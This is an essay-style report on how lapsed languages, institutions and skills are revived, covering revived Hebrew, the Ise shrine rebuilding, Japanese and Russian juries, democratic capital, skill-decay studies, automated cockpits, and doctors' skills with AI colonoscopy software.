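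Ghil'ad Zuckermann, a linguist and native speaker of modern Hebrew, argues that its revivers created a hybrid of Hebrew and Yiddish, with contributions from Russian, Polish, Arabic and other languages, rather than the language they wanted to bring back. He calls this hybrid "Israeli". Most of the early revivers spoke Yiddish and carried over habits from it without realizing it. Later immigrants had much less influence because the grammar had already settled when they learned the language. He also proposes that a feature is more likely to survive if several of the contributing languages share it.

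One of his examples is "I have this book". Older Hebrew has no verb for "have", so the formal version is *yesh li ha-sefer ha-ze*, literally "there is to me this book", in which the book is the subject. Israelis normally say *yesh li et ha-sefer ha-ze*. The added word, *et*, marks a direct object, so they treat the book as something the speaker "has", as a Yiddish speaker would. Even people who correct this usage say the equivalent of "there is to me him" for "I have it", never "there is to me he".

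Possession has changed in another way. "My grandfather" in older Hebrew is *savi*, one word whose ending means "my", whereas Israelis usually say *saba sheli*, with a separate word for "my", as in Yiddish.

Zuckermann thinks words are the easiest part of a language to revive, and pronunciation and habits of thought the hardest. In the 1920s and 1930s, a group of activists in Palestine tore down foreign-language signs and disrupted Yiddish theatre. But they did not object to *ma nishma*, a greeting made of Hebrew words that copies the Yiddish for "what does one hear?". People are much less likely to notice a foreign pattern in their own speech than a foreign word, so they are less likely to ban it.

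Other linguists accept much of this evidence and still regard modern Hebrew as a later stage of the same language. Doron argues mainly against a more radical theory, that Hebrew supplied only vocabulary for a grammar taken from elsewhere. If that were true, the new constructions should come entirely from the other languages, but the studies Doron introduces found that many are altered forms of older Hebrew constructions.

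One of these studies is Moshe Taube's history of the Hebrew sentence "I have this book". In Slavic languages, a noun takes a special form in sentences meaning "there isn't any". Yiddish speakers copied this into their own negative sentences, using the form for a direct object. When they learned Hebrew, they used the direct-object form in positive sentences as well. They were doing so before 1911, when Hebrew had hardly any native speakers. On Taube's account, the change began with the learners' other languages, but the sentence pattern they changed came from biblical Hebrew.

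The first native speakers of modern Hebrew learned it from adults who had studied it as a second language, and Doron does not claim that this was normal transmission. *Language Contact, Continuity and Change in the Genesis of Modern Hebrew* (Doron, Rappaport Hovav and colleagues, 2019) treats the case as a kind of language shift that differs from both creoles and mixed languages. The remaining disagreement with Zuckermann is largely about how much a language can change and still keep its name. For example, the word *shel* in *saba sheli* was already common in Hebrew texts from around AD 200. Doron can cite it as continuity, and Zuckermann can cite it as a feature that survived because Yiddish had something similar.

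In *Let my people know!*, Zuckermann and Holzman (2014) report that most Israeli students do not understand the Hebrew Bible, and they blame schools for teaching it as if it were written in the students' own language. Such difficulty is weaker evidence of a break in a language's history than it may seem, because modern Greeks also need training to read Homer, although Greek has had native speakers without interruption since his time.

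Zuckermann concedes that he cannot show every revived language must be a hybrid. He argues that the Hebrew revivers had exceptional motivation and records and still failed to keep their mother tongues out of the revived language, so others are unlikely to do better. Hawaiian gives him some support, although it still had elders who were native speakers. The linguist Keao NeSmith has described a "Neo-Hawaiian" that differs from the elders' speech and spread through schools where most teachers had learned Hawaiian as a second language.

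Records can introduce their own distortions. Zuckermann has worked with the Barngarla people of South Australia, whose language had no native speakers after the 1960s. Their main source is a dictionary that a German missionary, Clamor Schürmann, published in 1844. In History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences' *Podcast episode 36*, Zuckermann says he extracted 3,500 words and a substantial grammar from Schürmann's work. But Barngarla has two *r* sounds that a German speaker could easily have confused, and nobody recorded its intonation or gestures. Barngarla also had different words for "we two" depending on whether the speaker was with a brother's child or a sister's child. Learners can memorise those words, but the kinship rules that made the distinction important have changed.

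### What communities want from a revival

Many people who revive a language do not judge success by how closely the result matches the old language. Wesley Leonard, a linguist and a citizen of the Miami Tribe, has argued that calling Myaamia extinct was wrong even when nobody spoke it, and that a community should set its own goals for its language. Some communities want their grandchildren to be native speakers, while others want greetings, songs and place names that mark who they are. A revival with the second goal can succeed without producing any fluent speakers.

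Whaanga's *Book review of Zuckermann, Ghil'ad. 2020. Revivalistics* quotes two Barngarla women who attended a workshop. Jenna Richards wrote that learning the language gave her a sense of identity, and Evelyn Walker wrote, "Our ancestors are happy!" Their words show what the work meant to them, but not how common their experience is. Whaanga adds that no systematic study had yet measured the effect of language revival on mental health.

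Communities also disagree among themselves. Zuckermann describes elders on the Tiwi Islands, near Darwin, who insisted on authentic speech, which he says drives young people to English. Heinrich (2022), in *33.1675, Review*, considers the harm done by purism one of the main lessons of Zuckermann's book, but finds its later chapters more inspirational than empirical. The elders have some reason to insist, since they can hear losses that learners cannot, but a learner who is afraid of making mistakes may stop speaking altogether.

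### Why some revivals went further than others

Good records make a revival possible, but they do not determine how far it goes. Irish has far better records than Myaamia, as well as native speakers, and still lost ground in daily use. Where records are very poor, revivers have to borrow from other languages. Zuckermann knows of only three surviving words of Nhawoo, another South Australian language, yet its revivers have published a dictionary with hundreds. They adapted most of them from Barngarla and another related language. The revived language may serve the community well, but nobody can check how closely it resembles what their ancestors spoke.

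Families matter because pupils can stop speaking a language when they leave school. Baldwin, Baird and Gawne all used the revived language with their own children, but a child also needs friends who speak it. The Manx school provides them, and it teaches most of its pupils the language, as parents once did. It will have to do the same for every new class unless enough former pupils raise their own children in Manx.

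Institutions do most to revive a language when they give people a reason to use it outside lessons. Hebrew schools in Palestine taught every subject in Hebrew, and their pupils then needed it for work and public life. Irish schools mostly taught Irish as a subject to children who could do everything else in English.

There are too few well-documented cases to tell how much each of these conditions contributes. Hebrew had all of them and, unlike the other revived languages described here, it also met a practical need. Jewish immigrants arrived in Palestine speaking Yiddish, Russian, Arabic, Judaeo-Spanish and other languages, and many had no better common language than Hebrew. Speakers of Manx, Myaamia and Hawaiian have to choose to use their language, because almost everyone they might speak it to also knows English.

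## Institutions and rituals suspended and later restored

A jury trial needs a judge who can explain the law to laypeople, lawyers who can argue in front of them, and officials who will release a defendant when the jury acquits. An election needs losing candidates who concede. Nobody has to know every role, but each person relies on the others to do theirs. Anyone reviving such an institution therefore has to train several kinds of people at once and persuade them to accept results they dislike.

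### The rebuilding of the Ise shrine

Every twenty years, carpenters at Ise Shrine, in central Japan, build copies of its main halls on plots beside the old ones. Priests move the deity into its new hall at night, and workers later take the old one down. The first transfer took place in 690, according to the *Encyclopedia of Shinto* entry "Shikinensengū". Preparations now take eight years. Builders replace more than sixty structures using about 14,000 pieces of timber, and craftspeople remake 1,576 vestments and treasures, including weapons, weaving tools and musical instruments.

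The 20-year interval between rebuildings at Ise suits the teaching of a craft. Someone who first helps at 20 can do responsible work at 40 and advise at 60, and builders can check details against the previous hall, which stands next door. According to *Ise Jingu*, published by MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the cycle helps pass on ancient building techniques. Its original purpose may have been different, since the halls have thatched roofs and posts sunk straight into the ground and soon decay.

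The Inner Shrine, one of Ise's two main shrines, was not rebuilt between 1462 and 1585. The imperial court had paid for the work with a rice tax on every province, but could no longer raise the money during a long period of civil war. The shrine missed six rebuildings, so nobody who worked on the revival had worked on one before, and few could have met anyone who had. The warlords who were reunifying Japan paid for the revival. Samurai Archives' *Ise Shrine* names Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu.

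When Ise Shrine was rebuilt, the carpenters had no sound building to copy. Inoue's *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi* reports that the halls had fallen into ruin, and that the priests and carpenters had "no exact memory" of them and rebuilt them "without precision". He argues that today's shrine therefore differs from the original. Its symmetrical layout, front steps and surrounding wooden corridors resemble those of Buddhist temples, though he does not say which of these features date from the revival.

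The priests were in a better position than the carpenters because they had written accounts of earlier rebuildings, the oldest surviving one from 1190, and had kept up a related ritual. When a roof leaked or a sacred post fell, they moved the deity to a temporary hall while workers repaired the main one. In *仮殿遷宮の研究*, a study of these temporary transfers, Horikawa (2021) notes that they continued during the long gap, and compares one from 1198 with the full rebuilding of 1190. The 1198 transfer had nine ceremonies, including raising the pillars, purifying the participants and moving the deity, while the rebuilding had about fourteen. But the temporary hall was made of logs with the bark still on, and nobody made new treasures for it. So in 1585 much of the ritual was probably still familiar, but craftsmen had gone without their main occasion to practise the finer crafts.

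Yamada, in *Muromachi-period Disasters and Ise Jingu*, attributes the temporary transfers mostly to a growing concern with omens and pollution, and rejects the explanation that the many medieval repairs are a sign that the builders' skills were already declining before the gap.

The revivers also made at least one deliberate change when they laid boards on the roof of the main hall. Thatch had sometimes rotted within about five years of a rebuilding. After the change, priests no longer had to move the deity because of rotten thatch. But the boards also ended the office of the men who repaired the thatch, a trade that had survived the civil wars.

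The shrine also changed during periods of regular rebuilding. Inoue compares the modern halls to a large craft object, because selected master carpenters refined them during the Shinto revival that followed the restoration of imperial rule in 1868. The Tokugawa government paid for the work from the seventeenth century, the modern state took over in 1869, and a religious corporation has run it since the Second World War. Even if the rebuilding had never lapsed, the shrine might have drifted just as far from its medieval form.

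### Juries in Japan

Japan had juries for only 15 years before the government suspended them in 1943. *Early Returns from Japan's New Criminal Trials* (Johnson 2023) gives several reasons. Defendants who chose a jury lost their right to appeal. Jurors only answered questions framed by the judge, who could reject their findings. Jury trials were also expensive and hard to administer. Defendants from any culture might have avoided a jury on these terms, though some analysts also argue that Japanese culture favoured professional judges. *The New Japanese Jury System* (Weber 2009) blames conservatives for narrowing the jurors' role "into impotence". Juries heard fewer than 500 cases in all, so few people had any experience of jury trials to lose.

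Japan brought laypeople back to its criminal courts in 2009 through a new system, rather than by restoring its earlier jury. In serious cases, six citizens now sit with three professional judges and decide both guilt and sentence with them, according to Yanase's *The Saiban-in (Lay Judge) Trial System and Its Democratic Impact*. The Tokyo Foundation describes the system as a blend of the Anglo-American jury and the European lay assessor. Courts choose the citizens at random for each trial, like jurors, but the citizens deliberate with the judges, as lay assessors do.

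The first lay judge trial took place in August 2009, after five years of preparation that Watson describes as intense in *A New Chapter in Japanese Social and Legal History*. *Japan's Lay Judge System Marks 15 Years* reports that 124,017 people had since served as lay judges or alternates. At twelve jurors a trial, the old juries would have involved about 6,000 people at most.

This is a replacement rather than a revival, and it offers little evidence about whether Japan could have revived the jury of 1928. But it shows how to restart an institution when the public has no experience of it. The beginners on each panel sit with three career judges, a profession Japan never lost. However, the beginners may simply defer to the judges teaching them.

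Lay participation had also survived in a minor form, in the panels of citizens that Japan set up after the war to review prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges. Weber considers them largely ineffective, but Watson (2016), in *The Jury 1928–1943*, notes that since 2009 the panels have been able to order a prosecution.

### Juries in Russia

Russia had a longer tradition of jury trials to revive. An 1864 reform introduced juries, which sat until the Bolsheviks abolished them as a bourgeois institution after the 1917 revolution. The tsars had already restricted them. According to Russian Life (2004), the government took any even remotely political case away from juries, and after Alexander II was assassinated in 1881, it sent all political cases to military courts. Soviet courts also included laypeople, but the two "people's assessors" who sat with each judge agreed with him so reliably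 that people called them "nodders".

A 1993 law restored jury trials in Russia, at first in part of the country. The Independent reported on the first trial, in the Volga city of Saratov, where jurors found two brothers guilty of manslaughter. The judge sentenced one to eighteen months in prison and the other to a year.

*Questions of Fact and Law in Russian Jury Trials* (Thaman, 2001) describes how the drafters of Russia's restored jury system rejected the general verdict used in Britain and America, in which jurors just find a defendant guilty or not guilty. Russian jurors instead answer a list of questions, as they did under the law of 1864. Statutes and old court decisions made it possible to reconstruct this part of the practice after 76 years.

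Restoring jury trials by statute did not give Russia people who knew how to run them. Judges who had led the questioning themselves in Soviet courts now had to leave much of it to the prosecution and defence, and explain the law to twelve jurors. For *The Resurrection of Trial by Jury in Russia*, Thaman (1995) watched eleven of the first fourteen trials and parts of four others, and interviewed judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers about the problems they had met. The United States government sponsored an exchange programme with Russia in which American judges took part.

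The jurors seem to have managed. According to the International Reporting Project's *Rundown Jury*, courts acquitted 0.5% of defendants in Soviet times, but the rate reached about 20% in 1997 and later settled at 15% in jury trials, about the same as in American federal jury trials. The 1997 figure presumably covers only jury trials, and if so, it is not closely comparable with the Soviet one. Even so, these jurors plainly did not convict automatically. Inexperience matters less for jurors than for most participants in an institution, because nearly all jurors everywhere are beginners.

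Officials were the greater obstacle, since most judges and prosecutors regarded juries as a threat to law and order. Thaman's *The Nullification of the Russian Jury* describes, among other problems, how prosecutors could avoid a jury by bringing a lesser charge. By 2004 juries were available everywhere except Chechnya, yet Thaman's *Jury Trial and Adversary Procedure in Russia* concludes that the reforms increasingly looked like "democratic window-dressing". Tyulkina (2017) describes how the government went on to undermine the jury, particularly in terrorism cases. In 2018, however, Russia extended juries to its district courts.

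Tsarist officials also took cases away from juries, within twenty years of introducing them, when everyone involved had current experience. The troubles after the long gap therefore don't show that officials had forgotten how to live with independent verdicts. A government that dislikes losing in court will restrict juries whether or not the practice has ever lapsed. The Russian case is better evidence that an institution needs powerful people to tolerate it than that a suspension destroys the skills it needs.

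### Democracy as a stock that builds up and wears away

Economists have looked for the effects of suspension in a much larger set of cases. Persson and Tabellini (2006), in *Democratic Capital*, suppose that people learn to value democracy by living in one, and that this makes them readier to defend it against a coup or to rise against a dictator. They call the accumulated experience democratic capital and model it with almost the same equation that Benkard used for an aircraft factory:

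z(t) = δz(t − 1) + (1 − δ)D(t)

Here z is a country's stock, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is 1 in a year of democracy and 0 in a year of autocracy. δ is the share of the stock that survives each year. A second variable, foreign democratic capital, measures how democratic the rest of the world is, giving nearer countries more weight.

Persson and Tabellini applied this to about 150 countries over as much as 150 years. They tried many values of δ and kept the one that best accounted for when countries gained or lost democracy. The best value was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on what else they included, so a country under autocracy loses between 1% and 6% of its stock each year. After 36 years, about the length of Franco's dictatorship in Spain, 70% of the stock would remain at a 1% annual loss and 11% at a 6% loss. Even the 6% rate is far slower than the forgetting Benkard found in aircraft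 production.

In an average year, a democracy had a 2–3% chance of collapsing. Raising its stock of domestic democratic capital from 0 to 1 would cut that chance by almost two percentage points. The same increase in an autocracy would raise its yearly chance of becoming a democracy by almost five points. A rise in foreign democratic capital the size of the one European countries experienced between 1970 and 2000 had effects nearly as big.

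Persson and Tabellini also separated recent experience from older experience. A democratic past made an autocracy more likely to become democratic again. But once a country was a democracy, only the length of its current democratic period seemed to make that democracy more secure. If that is right, earlier experience helps a country restore democracy but does not make the restored democracy more secure than a new one.

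These results could be misleading if some countries have a lasting feature, such as a particular social structure, that makes democracy both start early and survive. A long democratic history would then be a sign of stability rather than its cause. When Persson and Tabellini checked for this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, the effect of democracy abroad survived, but the effect of domestic capital reversed. They suspect the reversal is due to the smaller sample, because the method discards every country that stayed democratic throughout, but they leave the question open. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the influence of other countries than for that of a country's own democratic history. The estimate of δ also comes entirely from the dates of political change, not from any measure of what citizens had forgotten.

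### Civic habits in Italian towns

Some civic habits may outlast the institutions that fostered them by centuries. From about the eleventh century, many towns in northern and central Italy governed themselves as communes, with their own consuls, courts and armed forces. Most had lost their independence or come under a lord by the end of the fifteenth century. The political scientist Robert Putnam suggested in 1993 that the experience of self-government still made people in those places readier to cooperate.

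In *Long-Term Persistence*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales tested the idea by comparing more than 5,000 towns in the northern half of Italy, about one in eighty of which had been a commune. Former communes had about two more non-profit associations per thousand inhabitants than other towns (the average was 6.4). They were also more likely to have an organ-donation association, and their pupils cheated less in a national mathematics test. These results account for differences in altitude, distance from the sea, population and inequality. Among the 400 largest towns, the difference in associations was about half as large.

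Neither of Persson and Tabellini's rates could produce such a result, because even at 1% a year, less than 1% of a stock would remain after 500 years. Guiso and his co-authors propose that what lasted was the belief that one's own efforts make a difference, which parents and teachers passed to children. They found this belief stronger among pupils in former communes. This belief is quite different from knowing how to run a commune, and nothing in the study suggests that the townspeople could have resumed self-government from memory.

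The practice may not have lapsed completely either. Some communes, including Florence and Genoa, kept many of their institutions under a lord. Guiso and colleagues found that towns that went through this stage now have 1.2 more associations per thousand people than other former communes. This fits the idea that people preserved civic habits by continuing to practise them.

As with democratic capital, the towns may have differed from the start. Good trade routes, for example, might have helped a town win independence then and support clubs and charities now. To address this, the study used the fact that bishops often guaranteed the sworn pacts from which communes grew. Northern towns that had a bishop by the year 1000 have more associations today, but those that gained one only after 1400 do not. In the south, where Norman kings prevented communes from forming, towns with early bishops have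 no more associations than others. These comparisons make it less likely that bishops or good locations explain the whole pattern.

They are not conclusive, because bishops in the north and south may have chosen different kinds of town. Southern towns with early bishops were also more likely to have an organ-donation association, although they had never been communes. And when Guiso and his co-authors used the bishops to estimate the effect of having been a commune, they found that it raised the probability of having an organ-donation association by 122 percentage points, which is impossible. The simple linear method may explain this, but so could other advantages of the bishops' towns.

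### Borrowing from places that never stopped

Japan and Russia both borrowed from working courts abroad. Japan combined two foreign models, and its older legal system was partly a response to Western powers, which had refused to let Japanese courts try their citizens until Japan modernised its laws. Russia drew on its own statutes of 1864 but could also observe juries in other countries. The carpenters who rebuilt the Ise shrine in 1585 had no other shrine like it to visit, although related buildings survived abroad. People in Sulawesi and the Philippines still build raised wooden houses with posts supporting the ridge, and Inoue reports that a few historians have begun to use these houses as a guide to prehistoric Japanese architecture.

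Such borrowing is possible only while someone continues the practice. The Polar Inuit regained the kayak because people on Baffin Island still built kayaks. If every country handed its trials or its lawmaking to AI at about the same time, they would all lose experience together. In Persson and Tabellini's terms, foreign democratic capital would fall to zero everywhere once no democracy was left. The same would apply to the habits of careful reasoning that Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, worries people could lose. Each country would have only its own records and its older citizens' memories to draw on.

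A practice that lapsed almost everywhere could still be hard to revive, because any community that kept it might be too small to maintain its skills or unwilling to teach them. But a single community might be enough to restore it. Hawaiians relearned deep-sea navigation from a man from one Micronesian island, and a few countries that kept human juries could similarly teach the countries that gave them up.

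## How fast trained people lose unused skills, and how fast they relearn them

The obvious people to restart a lapsed practice are those who used to do it. How well they would manage depends on how much they have forgotten and how long they would need to relearn it. Psychologists have mostly measured these separately, and the findings on relearning are more encouraging. People often perform badly on their first attempt after a long break, then improve much faster than they did as beginners.

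### Forgetting curves and savings

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first careful measurements of forgetting around 1880, using himself as the only subject. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited for anything from 20 minutes to 31 days, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. He called the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed the "savings":

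savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

Suppose a woman learns a list of syllables in 20 minutes and a month later cannot recall any of them. If she then relearns the list in 15 minutes, her savings are (20 − 15)/20, or 25%. She had clearly kept something, although she would have scored zero on a recall test.

Ebbinghaus's savings were 58% after 20 minutes and 34% after a day, but still 21% after 31 days. Plotted on a graph, they form the forgetting curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* gives a mathematical proof that savings do not depend on how well the person first learned the material, which makes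 it easier to compare people who started from different levels.

Early experimenters found savings in practical skills as well as in memorized syllables. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes how one of them, Swift, taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days brought him back to his old standard, his savings were 78%. Another, Hill, learned to type in five months of daily practice, then tried again after 25 years without practice and once more after 50 years, when over 80. In all these early studies, relearning took less time than learning had. The subjects were few and were often the experimenters themselves, who may have tried harder than most people would. Hill's relearning at 25 years must also have helped at 50.

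### How much people lose before they retrain

Most later researchers measured how much worse people perform when they are first tested after a break. Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled this work in a 1998 meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A person who loses one standard deviation falls from the middle of a group of newly trained people to a level that only about 16% of them would be below. Tatel gives these averages for 178 of the results:

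| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Tatel also quotes a figure of −1.40 for gaps of more than a year. Either figure rests on three results, while about half of all the results come from gaps of a week or less. The losses don't grow steadily down the table, presumably because each row covers different tasks and different people. The table doesn't show that someone is better off after three months without practice than after two weeks.

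Much of the loss in the first week may be due to the kind of task tested. Arthur and colleagues included exercises such as memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel applied their method to studies from the same period, but kept only skills that involve movement, and found that accuracy fell by just 0.13 standard deviations in the first week. Arthur and colleagues also found larger losses on cognitive tasks, which call for problem-solving or decisions (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75).

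Arthur and colleagues also compared closed tasks, which follow a fixed sequence to a definite end (such as stripping a rifle), with open tasks, which need constant adjustment (such as keeping a sight on a moving target). Earlier reviewers had concluded that people retain open tasks better, but Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss on open tasks (1.04) than on closed ones (0.71). They suspected this was because most of the open tasks in their sample were also cognitive. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis by Wang, supports that suspicion. Wang looked only at training relevant to workplaces and found a smaller loss on open tasks (0.30) than on closed ones (0.44), as the earlier reviewers had. The average loss was also much smaller than in Arthur and colleagues' analysis, at 0.38, though none of the gaps exceeded six months.

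*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, is the largest synthesis. It pools 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. With each month of little or no use, accuracy fell by another 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for a mixture of the two.

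These rates are useful for deciding when to hold a refresher course, but they are a poor guide to what happens over decades. In Tatel's main sample, only 14 of 493 gaps lasted more than a year, and Tatel left the two longest, of five and ten years, out of the calculation because they would have distorted the trend. The trend is also a straight line, which cannot continue forever because nobody can lose more skill than they had. Many participants had only just finished a course. Tatel notes that most people finish training before a skill becomes automatic, so someone with 20 years of daily practice may well forget more slowly.

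The estimates of skill loss may also be too low, because people start relearning during the test and researchers often report only an average over several attempts. A golfer who misses the first putt badly and then putts well will appear to have forgotten very little. A poor first attempt matters more in CPR, because a patient whose heart has stopped depends on the first few chest compressions.

For a profession that wants to resume its old work, the time needed to relearn probably matters more than the quality of the first attempt. The meta-analyses do not estimate this time, because they were designed to measure forgetting, and relearning interfered with that measurement. In these studies, occasional chances to use a skill seemed to slow the loss of accuracy, even when they were too few to count as regular practice.

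### Pilots and the automated cockpit

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. American rules reflect this difference. After six months without flying, pilots may no longer fly on instruments, but they may still fly in clear weather without passengers for up to almost two years.

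Airline pilots today fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how this affects their skills by testing 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation switched on. All 16 said they had practised flying by hand a good deal in their first training, but only two still did so, even occasionally, with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls.

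The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. During the arrival without these aids, they strayed off course on only one of 48 occasions. They made more speed errors, especially when climbing away from an abandoned landing, but Casner and colleagues considered them rusty rather than incapable.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight computer, the pilots had to find their way with radio beacons and paper charts, which none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. The trouble came when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next:

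- Four did not set the final course printed on the chart.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing.
- Three descended below the minimum safe altitude.
- Six then flew the wrong heading.

Only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do. Three-quarters followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off between four and 13 times. In 2009, an Air France crew stalled an Airbus over the Atlantic after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, and all 228 people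 on board died.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their mental skills unless they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but with 16 people and a single session, it is equally possible that the inattentive pilots had always been worse at these tasks. The study also has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the conclusion that they lost skill is inferred from their memories of their training. They may never have been much good at diagnosing unusual failures. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

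Regulators have been slow to find out how widespread the problem is. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had no adequate way to assess airline pilots' manual flying and was poorly equipped to determine how often they did it. In 2022 the agency issued guidance encouraging airlines to let pilots practise manual flying.

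### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such problems are likely wherever a person supervises a machine. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which tend to be routine, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets little practice, and a machine usually fails when something unusual is happening. So the operator has to handle the hardest cases with less recent experience than someone who did the whole job by hand.

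More reliable machines can make this worse, because the operator takes over even less often. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Employers have little incentive to pay for training in work the machine almost always does well, because it seems wasteful until the machine fails. Her argument would be weaker if machines also handled the rare cases, and today's AI systems handle far more of them than 1983 control systems did. But it still applies to people who take the work back by choice, because they would have to handle the hard cases as well as the routine ones.

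### Accountants who lost their software

A Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees discovered by accident how much its accountants had forgotten. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) were studying automation in general at the firm when they found staff struggling with work that a program used to do, a case they report in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. The program tracked depreciation, the loss in value of clients' buildings, vehicles and machines. Finnish accounting and tax rules treat depreciation differently, so someone has to reconcile the two sets of figures every year.

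*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account than the 2018 paper, dates the firm's use of the program from 2008 to 2015, while the earlier paper puts it at over a decade. The program made so few mistakes that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. One accountant remembered losing interest in training on changes in the tax rules, because the program would take care of those anyway. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. They wanted simpler computer systems and did not realise how much the accountants relied on the program.

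The accountants no longer knew how to calculate and report many of the depreciations by hand. They did not know everything the program had done, so they could not tell the managers which features its replacement needed. The program had also allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures. Nobody took this over, and the firm noticed the omission only when balance sheets failed to match and the tax agency and clients began asking why. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The accountant responsible for keeping colleagues up to date had left soon after the change, so part of the loss was organisational forgetting of the kind NNSA suffered with Fogbank.

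To recover their skills, the accountants worked backwards from the old program's records to see how it had calculated its figures. They studied tax law, solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals. The firm sent them on courses, which were now compulsory, and hired consultants from the program's maker to correct the worst errors. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not give the cost, but besides the fees, the effort took a lot of working time. One accountant who had handled fixed assets as a sideline now spent most of her time on them.

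This evidence comes from mostly retrospective interviews, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. The 2018 study found only three people who had worked with both systems. The program followed fixed rules and did not use AI, though *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the case alongside that of doctors in Poland who, within months of getting an AI assistant, found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without it. The firm also had more help than a whole profession could count on, because one of its directors and the consultants still knew the work well. If every accountant in Finland had used the same program, the maker's staff might have been the only people left to ask.

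### People who never had the skill

Almost everyone in these studies had once been competent, and most had been out of practice for months or a few years. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that people can resume a skill after delegating it for a short time. If radiologists stopped reading images for five years, the results for pilots suggest that they would still handle the equipment well and would need the most retraining in diagnosis. For gaps of several decades, there are only a few cases like Hill, who was relearning typing rather than a skill such as flying or auditing.

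A generation that never learned a skill has no savings in relearning, because savings are measured against a person's own first learning. Bainbridge noticed that the people supervising automated plants in her day were mostly former manual operators, and that the plants depended on skills their successors would not have. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their encouraging results on hand-flying assume pilots master it first, and might no longer hold if airlines cut back on that training.

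One of the three people at the accounting firm who had used both systems was already in this position. She had not done this work before the firm had the program, so she had no manual skill to lose. When the firm stopped using the program, she had to learn to do the work manually for the first time, from colleagues who were themselves trying to remember how.

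## What AI assistance does to the skills of the people who use it

The Finnish accountants went years without doing depreciation by hand, but nobody had measured their skills beforehand. Studies of AI assistants usually include a comparison group or an earlier score, but researchers tend to test people within minutes or months of their first using the AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments mainly cover students and novices, while data on AI use at work come mostly from people who already have the skill. An experiment on students can show that AI use keeps people from learning a skill, but it is weak evidence about whether experts who hand work over to AI will forget how to do it. The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy.

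### Colonoscopy in Poland, Japan and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like one. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that the adenoma detection rate had fallen at four Polish centres after detection software arrived in late 2021. They compared the three months before with the three months after, counting only the 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 28 years. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of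 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One possible reason is that doctors may get used to waiting for the software to mark something. In an earlier eye-tracking study, people moved their eyes less over the image when they had the software.

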